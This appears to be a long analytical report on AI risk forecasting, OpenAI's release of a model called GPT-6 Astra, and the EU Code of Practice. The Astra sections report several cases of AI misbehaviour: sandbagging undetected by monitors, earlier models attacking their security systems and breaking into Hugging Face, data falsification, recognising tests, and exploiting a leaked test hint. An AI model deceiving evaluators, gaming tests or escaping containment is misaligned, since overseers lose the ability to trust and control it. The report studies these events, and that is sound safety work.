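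The main disagreement is about who bears the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor put it on those who would restrict AI, since restrictions limit people's freedom. Someone could use the same principle to put it on developers, since releasing a model exposes people to a risk they never agreed to. Better forecasts can't settle which of these claims takes priority.

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, defended the use of probabilities for rare or unique events in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). According to an automatically generated summary of her post, probabilities make it possible to track who predicts AI progress accurately, and they complement other tools such as scenario planning. The first advantage is a good reason to forecast AI progress, because those forecasts can be scored within a few years. It supports forecasting extinction only if skill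 at forecasting progress carries over to forecasting extinction.

Even inaccurate probabilities can help officials who disagree, because numbers reveal differences that a word like "serious" hides. The officials can then ask which step in their reasoning explains the gap.

### What the track records show

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI experts, superforecasters and others spent several months trying to persuade one another about threats to humanity. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and a quarter of the experts put it at 12% or more. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, and three-quarters of superforecasters put it at 1% or less. Few participants changed their minds, even though the organisers paid them for persuading others.

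In September 2025 the institute compared the tournament's short-term forecasts with what had happened. Overall, neither group was clearly more accurate, but both had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the domain experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July.

That result favours the experts by a factor of almost four, but it covers only one question about the speed of progress and has limited bearing on the dispute about extinction. Suppose a superforecaster's 0.38% came from a 50% chance that extremely capable AI would arrive this century and a 0.76% chance of extinction if it did. If the superforecaster became certain it would arrive, the estimate would rise only to 0.76%, about a quarter of the median expert's 3%. Most of the gap would be about what happens after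 such AI arrives. This fits a follow-up study that traced many of the disagreements to broader differences in worldview.

In a 2026 report on the future of AI research, the Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert on its panel, which Narayanan advises, is substantially underestimating AI progress. A model also passed the virologists' troubleshooting test about five years earlier than forecast. A developer that relies on expert forecasts to schedule its safeguards should therefore plan for capabilities to arrive before the median forecast date. But it shouldn't raise every risk estimate accordingly, because forecasters overestimated how much AI would help in the laboratory trial.

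### Ten years without a catastrophe

Suppose one forecaster puts the annual risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% and another at 0.1%. Ten years pass without one. The chance of that was

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90% if the first is right

0.999¹⁰ ≈ 99% if the second is right

The likelihood ratio is about 0.91. Someone who began by thinking the two forecasters equally likely to be right would now give the first a 48% chance of being right. Lowering that to 5% would take about 325 years without a catastrophe, far longer than the AI systems in question would be in use.

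A catastrophe would give them much stronger evidence. If one happened in the first year, it would favour the higher estimate by ten to one. But an extinction would leave no one to use that evidence, and nobody wants to learn from a lesser catastrophe either.

The 272-expert study has the same difficulty. If a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening within five years, there is a 90% chance that it won't, and if the risk is 1%, there is a 99% chance that it won't. The absence of a catastrophe from one of the 24 risks by September 2030 will therefore be only weak evidence about whether the panel's estimate for that risk was ten times too high. Counting all 24 risks together would provide more evidence if they were independent, but the more closely they are linked, the less the extra risks add.

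One way round this is to count smaller events. Suppose analysts believe that 100 serious but contained incidents happen for every catastrophe. An annual catastrophe risk of 1% then implies about one such incident a year, while 0.1% implies one a decade. If incidents happen independently, the chance of three years without one is about 5% at the higher risk and 74% at the lower. Counting incidents for three years can therefore provide more evidence than waiting centuries for a catastrophe.

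The weak point is the figure of 100. Astronomers can connect small impacts to large ones because the same physics governs both. The blogger titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend. Any trend would also describe present systems, whereas the worry is about future ones. Incident counts are therefore more useful for frequent harms such as fraud, where the large cases resemble the small ones, than for an AI system that escapes human control. For that kind of catastrophe, a low count might mean that the risk is low or that no system can cause it yet.

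## How AI developers reach release decisions from mixed evidence

A developer has to decide whether to release a new model mostly from tests, because learning how often the model causes serious harm could take years. OpenAI's decisions about GPT-6 Astra in August and September 2026 are a detailed example. OpenAI compared test results with capability thresholds, asked specialists what the results meant and left the conclusion to its leadership. It did not publish a probability of harm at any step.

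### Who advises and who decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research. It aims to prevent severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each kind of capability has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model that reaches Critical creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development as well.

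The decision takes five steps:

1. Staff run automated tests. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical.
2. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company.
3. The group judges whether the model has reached the level, or asks for deeper research such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study.
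4. If the model has reached it, the group reviews a second report, on safeguards. It can recommend release, further testing or stronger safeguards.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision.

OpenAI notes that these two reports resemble those in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The test scores inform the third step but do not decide it, because the group applies "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". For example, it might discount a high score if the test turned out to be faulty.

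The advisory group has little in common with a Delphi panel. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and chair for one-year terms, so they answer to the people they advise. The chair makes the group's final decisions instead of pooling members' judgements by a rule. The group can choose whether to ask independent experts for an opinion, and the leadership can decide without consulting the group. The main check is the board of directors, which can reverse a decision.

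### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches this level if, given only a goal, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It cited expert views and internal tests from the previous few days, but published no scores. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. "Cannot rule out" is a low bar for taking precautions because it requires OpenAI to act unless it has good evidence that the model is below the threshold.

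Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on the latest models OpenAI intended to release. The company's largest planned training run remained on hold. OpenAI said it was slowing down because of the preliminary evidence about Astra and the July incident in which other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face. The incident had shown that OpenAI's isolation of its models could fail, which was enough reason to repair it before training stronger models.

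On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classified Astra as Critical. It first cited the model's score of 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build working attacks from known flaws in V8, a widely used program for running JavaScript. Astra might have learned about these flaws in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed ones. Astra did much better on it than OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws.

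OpenAI's specialists also set Astra to attack a browser and an operating system. They supervised it for safety but could not suggest ideas, because the Critical definition requires a model to work without human help. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The specialists then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they had Astra adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

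Evidence from outside OpenAI was less clear. Irregular, a security company, gave Astra 226 tasks involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a target with all its defences in place. OpenAI does not explain why its own specialists got a different result, but the targets, the time allowed or the tools may have differed.

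Overall judgement doesn't always favour the more convenient answer. The first condition for Critical refers to "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI describes successful attacks on only two, so it could have argued that Astra had not quite met the definition. Instead it gave more weight to its specialists' results than to Irregular's, which led to tighter restrictions.

### The instruction to halt

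At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The 2025 framework does not contain such a standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but on 18 August 2026 it still described the revision as future work.

In the meantime, OpenAI continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. It restarted its large training run on 28 August, four days before it classified Astra as Critical. Whether this was consistent with the instruction depends on two questions the framework leaves open. One is whether the duty to halt begins when OpenAI cannot rule out the Critical level or only once that level is confirmed. The other is whether the security requirements introduced in August count as the missing standard. OpenAI could reasonably say they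 do, but outsiders have no text to compare them with.

### How the biology tests were combined

OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology, the level for models that give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. It used four tests of laboratory knowledge, with indicative thresholds based on human experts' performance. Astra refused to answer some questions, which could make its scores understate its ability, so OpenAI also calculated each score with refusals counted as correct.

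| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting in virology | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed two of the four thresholds on its plain scores and three on its adjusted scores. On either set of scores, it would have been rated High if passing one threshold were enough, but not if it had to pass all four. Under a majority rule, the rating would have depended on how OpenAI counted refusals. The choice of rule can change the result, as can the choice between the mean and the median for an expert panel, and OpenAI's framework does not specify the rule in advance.

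OpenAI called its conclusion precautionary and said that laboratory studies might change it. The 2025 trial with novices showed why they might, because models that did very well on virology questions had not clearly helped people complete the laboratory work.

The Critical level in biology concerns much greater abilities, such as helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI used four tests in which Astra predicted how proteins or viruses would behave. Astra scored below the indicative threshold on all four, so OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical.

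This is a less strict standard than "cannot rule out". OpenAI describes its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, so a low score does not by itself rule out higher ability. The model might also be sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could do this without its monitors noticing, in trials where OpenAI pushed the model to evade them. For the Critical biology tests, OpenAI also used a version of Astra trained not to refuse, which deals with refusals but would not necessarily expose deliberate wrong answers.

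### Expert surveys compared with a Delphi

OpenAI says it is difficult to set thresholds for the Critical biology tests. For three of the four tests, it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. It had surveyed 20 experts for two older tests that it is now retiring. These surveys are the closest thing to formal expert elicitation in the Astra assessment.

| | Delphi panel | OpenAI's surveys |
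|---|---|---|
| Who answers | Experts chosen by the organisers | 14 or 20 outside experts, whom OpenAI does not identify |
| Anonymity | Panellists do not know who gave which answer | Not reported |
| Feedback | Panellists see the group's answers and can revise their own | Not reported |
| Pooling | A formula, such as the median | Not reported; OpenAI's staff also used their own judgement |
| Scoring | None in a classical Delphi; some later methods use seed questions | Not reported |

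The experts were at least outside the company, which makes them more independent than the advisory group, but OpenAI did not publish their individual answers or the spread. In one test, Astra had to predict how mutations change the function of a human protein. Its best score was 0.40, on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction, and the threshold was 0.60. That threshold could have come from 14 experts who all answered between 0.55 and 0.65, in which case they would all agree that Astra was well short. It could also have come from a panel where five experts answered below 0.40, and more than a third of the panel would then think Astra had already crossed the threshold they chose.

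In the surveys, experts helped choose the score that would count as a warning, but they were not asked to make the decision. The reported questions did not cover how much danger such a score implies or how likely OpenAI's safeguards were to fail.

### Measuring AI research by test tasks

OpenAI judged Astra to be below High in AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The tests measured something narrower. In one, Astra had to find the causes of 41 real faults in research experiments, a task that had taken experienced researchers hours or days. It solved 32. OpenAI says this was below its indicative threshold but does not give the threshold.

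Success on such tasks is an imperfect measure of how much time Astra would save researchers. Finding faults may be a small part of their work, and Astra could save them a great deal of time even if it failed some of the tasks. Comparing researchers' output with and without the model would measure the benefit more directly.

A cheaper alternative is to survey the researchers. They know the work and have seen the model's mistakes, but they are employees of the company that wants to release it, and they may have discussed their answers with each other. Having someone outside the company collect the answers privately would reduce the pressure to agree. The organisers could also check the answers against a sample of timed tasks, which would partly replace seed questions. Without these steps, ten similar answers from close colleagues might provide little more evidence than one.

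### Whether the safeguards were good enough

OpenAI could release Astra despite its Critical classification if it judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. On 1 September, OpenAI said that they did. It considered both misuse of the model and harmful actions the model might take without authorisation.

Against misuse, it reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. How reassuring that is depends on what happens when an attacker keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be

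1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%

The real figure could be higher or lower, because attempts aren't independent and the test covered only the model's own refusals. OpenAI also has separate systems that block dangerous answers and suspend suspicious accounts. Someone has to judge how well these safeguards work together, because their failures may share a cause.

OpenAI tested for unauthorised actions by checking whether models would attack the surrounding security systems when they could not solve a hacking task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI also added monitoring that can stop Astra mid-task.

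OpenAI then released the model with restricted functions, initially limiting advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, with access for vetted defenders to follow. According to OpenAI, the ordinary version of Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing code to show that a flaw can be exploited, while the version for vetted defenders completed 92%. The restrictions gave OpenAI an option between releasing the model in full and holding it back. However, in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

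### What outside testers could see

Several organisations tested Astra before its release on 3 September. The table summarises some of the results that OpenAI published.

| Tester | Subject | Result | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Cyberattacks | Astra solved 86 of 226 tasks | No success against fully hardened targets |
| SecureBio | Biology safeguards | Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse | The answers it did give may vary in how dangerous they are |
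| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task | Three days of testing, and Astra often recognised the tests |
| UK AI Security Institute | Unauthorised actions and sabotage | No sabotage of safety research, but some attacks on off-limits targets in simulations | Astra may behave differently outside simulations |
| Four private red-teaming companies | Jailbreaks | None serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria | OpenAI set the criteria |

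Astra misbehaved much less often in Apollo's tests than GPT-5.6 Sol, which falsified data in 36 of 100 runs. Apollo concluded that this low rate was not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned being tested in about half of the samples, and a model that recognises a test might behave well whatever it would do elsewhere. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood ratio was therefore close to 1.

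The testers had more access than the public. SecureBio, for example, could use a version of Astra without the usual refusals, and the red-teaming companies could see which safeguard had blocked an attack. But each tested only part of the case for release. OpenAI does not report that any of them reviewed the advisory group's recommendation or judged whether the evidence as a whole was good enough.

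The outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming safety case went further in this respect. Its reviewers had an argument to examine, and they found a doubtful premise that no test of the model would have revealed. OpenAI's internal Safeguards Report is a comparable document, and it informed both the advisory group's recommendation and the leadership's decision. The public summary omits details that OpenAI considers unsuitable for disclosure, such as information that could help attackers. Such concerns are a good reason to withhold the details from the public, but a weaker reason to withhold them from a small group of reviewers bound to secrecy.

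### The case for overall judgement

Several scores in the Astra documents would have misled anyone who applied them mechanically. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given but still earned full marks by using a different, older flaw that it recalled. The score therefore overstated how well Astra could work from unfamiliar material.

In another test, models had to find the one protein in a group of five that would bind to a target. The test was meant to hide the fact that there was only one. Some earlier versions of Astra inferred this from the name of a setting in the test environment, which contained "single_true". OpenAI is retiring the test. If a rule had tied release to this score, the hint could have inflated the score and blocked the release of a harmless model.

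Tests also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI has dropped two older cybersecurity tests because its models score near the maximum, and it may drop two of the four biology tests for the High level. A rule based on an old test would either trigger for every new model or need frequent revision, and each revision would give the company another chance to move the threshold.

OpenAI uses fixed triggers where they suit the problem. When its monitoring system detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it alerts staff from three teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule works because the pause is short and easy to reverse. Holding back a finished model because of a false alarm would be a much greater loss, so the company has a stronger reason to look at all the evidence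 in that case.

### The case against discretion

That cost also leads critics to distrust the company's judgement. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI does not say how sure it must be that its safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The framework's word "sufficiently" could mean a 1% or a 0.001% chance of severe harm. Two members of the advisory group could apply these different standards and both vote for release without realising they disagree.

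The people who decide whether to release a model also bear the commercial cost of delay. OpenAI says its security work in the summer of 2026 imposed great costs and delays on its research. Its leadership, with advisers it had appointed, had to weigh those losses against a risk that falls mostly on other people.

Competition can also affect the standard. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. To do so, it must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The last condition stops OpenAI from dropping to its competitor's level, but several companies with the same clause could still lower their standards one after another.

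Astra is some evidence against the most cynical view, since OpenAI delayed the model and restricted it. OpenAI also published the attacks and the scores, so outsiders can see why it thought Astra was dangerous. But they have much less information about why OpenAI was satisfied that the safeguards were enough 25 days after it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level.

### The place of forecasts and panels

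In its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI assigned its Preparedness team to forecast risks and report them to the Safety Advisory Group. Under the 2025 version, a forecast can lead OpenAI to scrutinise a model while it is still in training, and models that OpenAI expects to reach the Critical level need additional safeguards during development.

OpenAI also held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity experts to prepare for the Critical level in biology. They helped it decide which obstacles to an attack mattered most and how to test for them, but OpenAI does not report asking them for probabilities. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has a chapter on outside expert input and explains how the company's practices fit new rules in California and the European Union. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, according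 to OpenAI (2026).

OpenAI's account of Astra's capabilities and safeguards does not describe a formal expert panel or a forecast deciding whether to release the model. OpenAI's procedure would not allow this, because the leadership makes every final decision. Before that decision, a panel could still estimate the probability that the safeguards would fail within a year. The leadership could disagree with the estimate, but the board would be able to ask about it.

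## Risk estimates and forecasts under the EU Code of Practice

OpenAI released Astra without publishing a probability of harm, but it has signed the EU Code of Practice, which requires providers (companies that put AI models on the market) to estimate the likelihood and severity of each major risk from their most advanced models. Providers can give these estimates in words instead of numbers. They must also forecast when they will have a more dangerous model.

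The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of its Safety and Security chapter. In a statement reproduced with the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they explain that they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies.

The chapter concerns systemic risks, which are large-scale risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Every provider it covers must assess four of them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Providers must also look for others, such as risks to public health.

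### The steps of an assessment

For each risk, the provider develops scenarios of how harm could happen and then works through the steps in the table.

| Step | What the provider must do | What it may choose |
|---|---|---|
| Model-independent information | Gather evidence that is not tied to one model | The methods, such as incident records, trend forecasts or expert panels |
| Model evaluations | Test the model, partly with open-ended tests | The tests, such as benchmarks, red-teaming or uplift trials |
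| Risk modelling | Trace the paths from the model to harm | The modelling method |
| Risk estimation | Estimate the probability and severity of harm | Numbers, words or a mixture |
| Acceptance | Compare the model with tiers fixed in advance, with a safety margin | Where the tiers lie and how large the margin is |
| Monitoring after release | Gather evidence about the model's use and effects | The methods, such as user reports or analysis of usage data |

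The first row lists forecasts and expert panels only as examples, so a provider could rely on a literature review and incident records without asking any expert for a judgement.

The rules for evaluations are stricter. Evaluators must be at least as good at getting results from the model as the people likely to misuse it, and must try to prevent sandbagging. Independent outsiders must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one already assessed or the provider has searched early and found nobody qualified. A provider that finds nobody qualified must allow for the extra uncertainty. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. Apollo Research had three days to test Astra, although OpenAI may not have relied on those tests to comply with the Code.

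A risk estimate can be a score such as "moderate", a pair of labels such as "unlikely" and "high impact", or a range of probabilities and costs. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, cannot tell from the word "unlikely" whether a provider means a 1% or a 20% chance per year.

Providers must also use estimation methods that are at least "state of the art", which the Code defines as going beyond best practice. Since SaferAI and others already produce numerical estimates, the AI Office might one day argue that a qualitative score such as "moderate" is no longer good enough. At present a provider would have the stronger argument, because the Code expressly allows qualitative scores and SaferAI's researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

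The modelling and estimation steps must take the earlier evidence into account, but the Code doesn't specify how to combine it. One of the chapter's vice-chairs, Marta Ziosi, later led the survey that lists this as an unsolved problem.

### Tiers and safety margins

A tier is a threshold that corresponds to a level of systemic risk. For the four compulsory risks, providers must define tiers by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. Providers may add risk estimates to the definition. A provider could therefore estimate a probability of harm without comparing it with a numerical limit. But it must explain why its tiers keep each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable.

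The Code's requirement for a tier that has not yet been reached may affect OpenAI, whose Preparedness Framework has only two levels. Astra has reached the higher one in cybersecurity, so OpenAI would have to define a third unless it uses different tiers to comply with the Code.

Providers must apply a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The Code sets no size for it, but it must take account of:

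- improvements in the model after the assessment
- tests that did not bring out the model's full ability
- the accuracy of similar assessments in the past
- safeguards that people may get around or switch off.

Suppose a provider's next cyber tier starts when a model completes 60% of a set of hacking tasks. In the past, the provider's first results have been about 8 percentage points too low, and better tools have added another 7 points after release. The provider should then act when a model scores 45%, which leaves a margin of 15 points. It can calculate this margin only if it has kept a record of earlier assessments and how they turned out.

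A provider may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. If it does not judge them acceptable, or can reasonably foresee that they will soon become unacceptable, it must take measures such as restricting the model or improving its safeguards, and then repeat the assessment.

The Code also requires providers to assign four risk responsibilities, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists as oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. In the arrangement that the Code presumes to be sufficient, the executive responsible for conducting risk assessments has no responsibility for research or product development, and so has less reason to prefer a low estimate.

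### What the AI Office receives

Providers give the AI Office two main documents. The Framework describes how the company assesses and reduces risk in general. The AI Office must get it without redactions within five business days of the company's final approval. The Model Report covers a particular model and includes:

- a detailed justification for accepting the risks, with the safety margins
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
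- the risk estimates and all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- how the company decided to proceed, and whether outsiders influenced the decision
- how it intends to develop the model over the next six months.

The AI Office normally receives the Model Report by the day of release. If it believes the provider is acting in good faith, it can accept a shorter interim report and wait up to 15 more business days for the full one. Unlike nuclear licensing in the United States, the Code does not require the regulator's approval before release.

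After release, providers must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with as few safeguards as possible. They generally have to update the report on their most capable models every six months. If a model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, the provider must report it within five days of learning of the model's involvement, or within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

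### Forecasting the next tier

Measure 1.1(2)(c) of the Code requires every Framework to include a forecast. For each risk with tiers, the provider must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. For example, a provider whose best model is in the second of four cyber tiers must estimate when it will have one in the third. The requirement covers unreleased models as well as released ones.

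The estimate can be a time range, such as 6 to 18 months, or a probability distribution, such as a 10% chance within six months and a 50% chance within a year. The provider must also explain its assumptions and uncertainties. A distribution is more useful for planning because it shows how likely a company is to be too late with its safeguards, while a range shows only that it might be. For example, if the safeguards for the next tier take a year to build, a company starting today has a 50% chance of being too late under the distribution above.

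This is a forecast of capability, not of harm, so events can prove it wrong within a few years. It resembles the forecasts of AI milestones that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. A provider also knows things that outside forecasters don't, including its training plans and the test results of unreleased models.

However, the company making the forecast also influences the outcome. It decides how much to spend on training, defines the tier and runs most of the tests that show whether a model has reached it. It could make a late forecast come true by postponing a test. It also has a reason to prefer a late date, because a company that expects a risk to become unacceptable soon must act before proceeding.

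Forecasts can also go out of date quickly. Providers must reassess their Frameworks at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think a Framework is no longer adequate. A yearly review could have missed most of the rise in Cybench scores during 2025.

### Pooling the companies' forecasts

Under the same measure, providers may take into account aggregate forecasts, surveys and other estimates produced with other providers. Companies that have signed the Code belong to a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. On 27 March 2026, the taskforce discussed pooling their estimates.

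At the Signatory Taskforce's meeting on 17 July, the AI Office explained how data on the use of released models can improve risk assessments, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. This could also help with forecasts, since providers must make their best efforts to collect monitoring data for them. The meeting also covered clauses that let a company go further because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe model, which the AI Office wants companies to use only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. CADE's account does not mention joint forecasts.

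Pooling could give governments a view of the whole industry. A hospital that needs to strengthen its defences cares when *any* company will have a model that can break through them. Suppose three companies each have a 30% chance of building one within a year. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

If the companies would all succeed or fail together, the probability is 30%. Which figure is closer depends on how much the companies rely on the same methods and hardware, so no single company's forecast can settle it.

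Pooling could also protect commercial secrets. A company might be willing to tell a neutral organiser, but not its competitors, that it expects a breakthrough in four months. With only a few companies, though, an average can reveal a lot. If three companies publish a mean of 14 months, one that answered 8 can work out that the other two averaged 17. Publishing only the median would reveal less.

Comparing the answers is harder because each company defines its own tiers. One company's next cyber tier might be a model that helps amateurs attack small firms, while another's might be a model that attacks well-defended systems unaided. If the first company estimates an 80% chance of reaching its tier within a year and the second estimates 20% for its own, the average of 50% is not the probability of any defined event. The companies would first have to agree on one question, such as whether any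 provider will have a model that completes a named set of tasks by a certain date.

A shared question would not remove shared errors. If n forecasts have errors of typical size σ (their standard deviation) and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the typical error of their average is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Suppose five companies' forecasts are each typically off by 12 months. If their errors are independent, the average is typically off by about 5 months. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average is typically off by about 11 months, so pooling improves accuracy only slightly. A high correlation is plausible because the companies see the same public benchmarks and use similar training methods. Most experts on the first biology panel made the same mistake about when a model would match the virologists.

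Pooling could also weaken accountability. If the date in the joint forecast turns out to be two years too late, a company without safeguards can say it relied on the industry's best estimate. The Code limits this excuse, because a provider may take a joint forecast into account but must still give its own estimate and reasons. The AI Office could keep these estimates independent by collecting each company's before showing it the pooled one, as the IDEA protocol does in its first round.

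### Who has signed and what the Commission can enforce

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, according to UGGC Avocats' *AI Act*.

Companies that do not sign the Code still have to obey the AI Act, but they must demonstrate compliance another way. The Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, but Samwald and colleagues state in the chapter's objectives that following it is not conclusive evidence.

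The Commission has been able to enforce these obligations since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Inadequate safeguards can cost a company €15 million, or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover if that turnover is above €500 million.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. Providers risk fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A forecast that turns out wrong is not necessarily misleading, so to fine a provider for one, the AI Office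 might have to show that the provider had privately expected something else.

The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models after the companies' models had broken into outside organisations. It had found the documents they disclosed voluntarily insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a report by Euronews. The reported subjects don't include either company's risk estimates or its forecast of the next tier, so there is no public sign that the AI Office has challenged them.

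The extent of the Commission's powers before a model's release is also unclear. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the Act does not apply during testing, but does apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. On either view, the Commission might be unable to enforce the Code's requirement that risk be acceptable before development continues.

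The public may never see a provider's forecast. Providers must publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. A sample framework hosted by METR has a section called "Current forecasts", but a provider could leave that section out of its public summary and still give the full framework to the AI Office.

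Providers also have a reason to avoid alarming estimates. In October 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of digital policy, said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Her position is sensible if "very dangerous" refers to the risk that remains after safeguards. But if officials apply it to the model's capabilities alone, a company that reports a dangerous capability may be worse off than one that calls the same capability a moderate risk.

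## Making a commitment checkable when it rests on expert judgement

A company that suffers for reporting a high risk has a reason to report a low one, so outsiders need a way to check what it does. Checking is easy if the company has promised to hold back any model that completes more than 60% of a named set of hacking tasks, because someone else can run the tasks and compare the score with that limit. But the score doesn't account for the attackers who might use the model or the defences they would face.

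Suppose a company promises to hold back any model that an expert panel gives at least a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year. This promise concerns the risk itself, but the company can influence the result by choosing the panel, the wording of the question or the evidence the panel sees. A commitment is verifiable only if someone outside the company can check both whether its condition has been met and whether the company has done what it promised.

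### Tripwires and the tests that stand in for them

Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, calls the capability that triggers such a promise a tripwire. In his main example, a model has the tripwire capability if its advice would give a malicious novice a substantial chance, such as more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The novice has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, but no deep expertise. The developer may deploy such a model only in ways that reliably keep this advice from determined users, and must store it so securely that terrorists are highly unlikely to steal it. Until the developer can do both, it should not deploy or even keep the model.

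People who disagree about how soon models will become dangerous can all accept this promise. Those who think the danger is decades away will expect the promise to require little more than running the tests.

This tripwire is a capability threshold, but it includes a probability that nobody can measure directly. Developers cannot ask novices to make a real weapon, and laboratory trials are slow, so they mostly rely on easier tests, such as biology questions. A model that fails these tests is probably far from the tripwire, but one that passes may or may not be close. Karnofsky therefore suggests leaving a buffer by acting when a model seems to be getting close.

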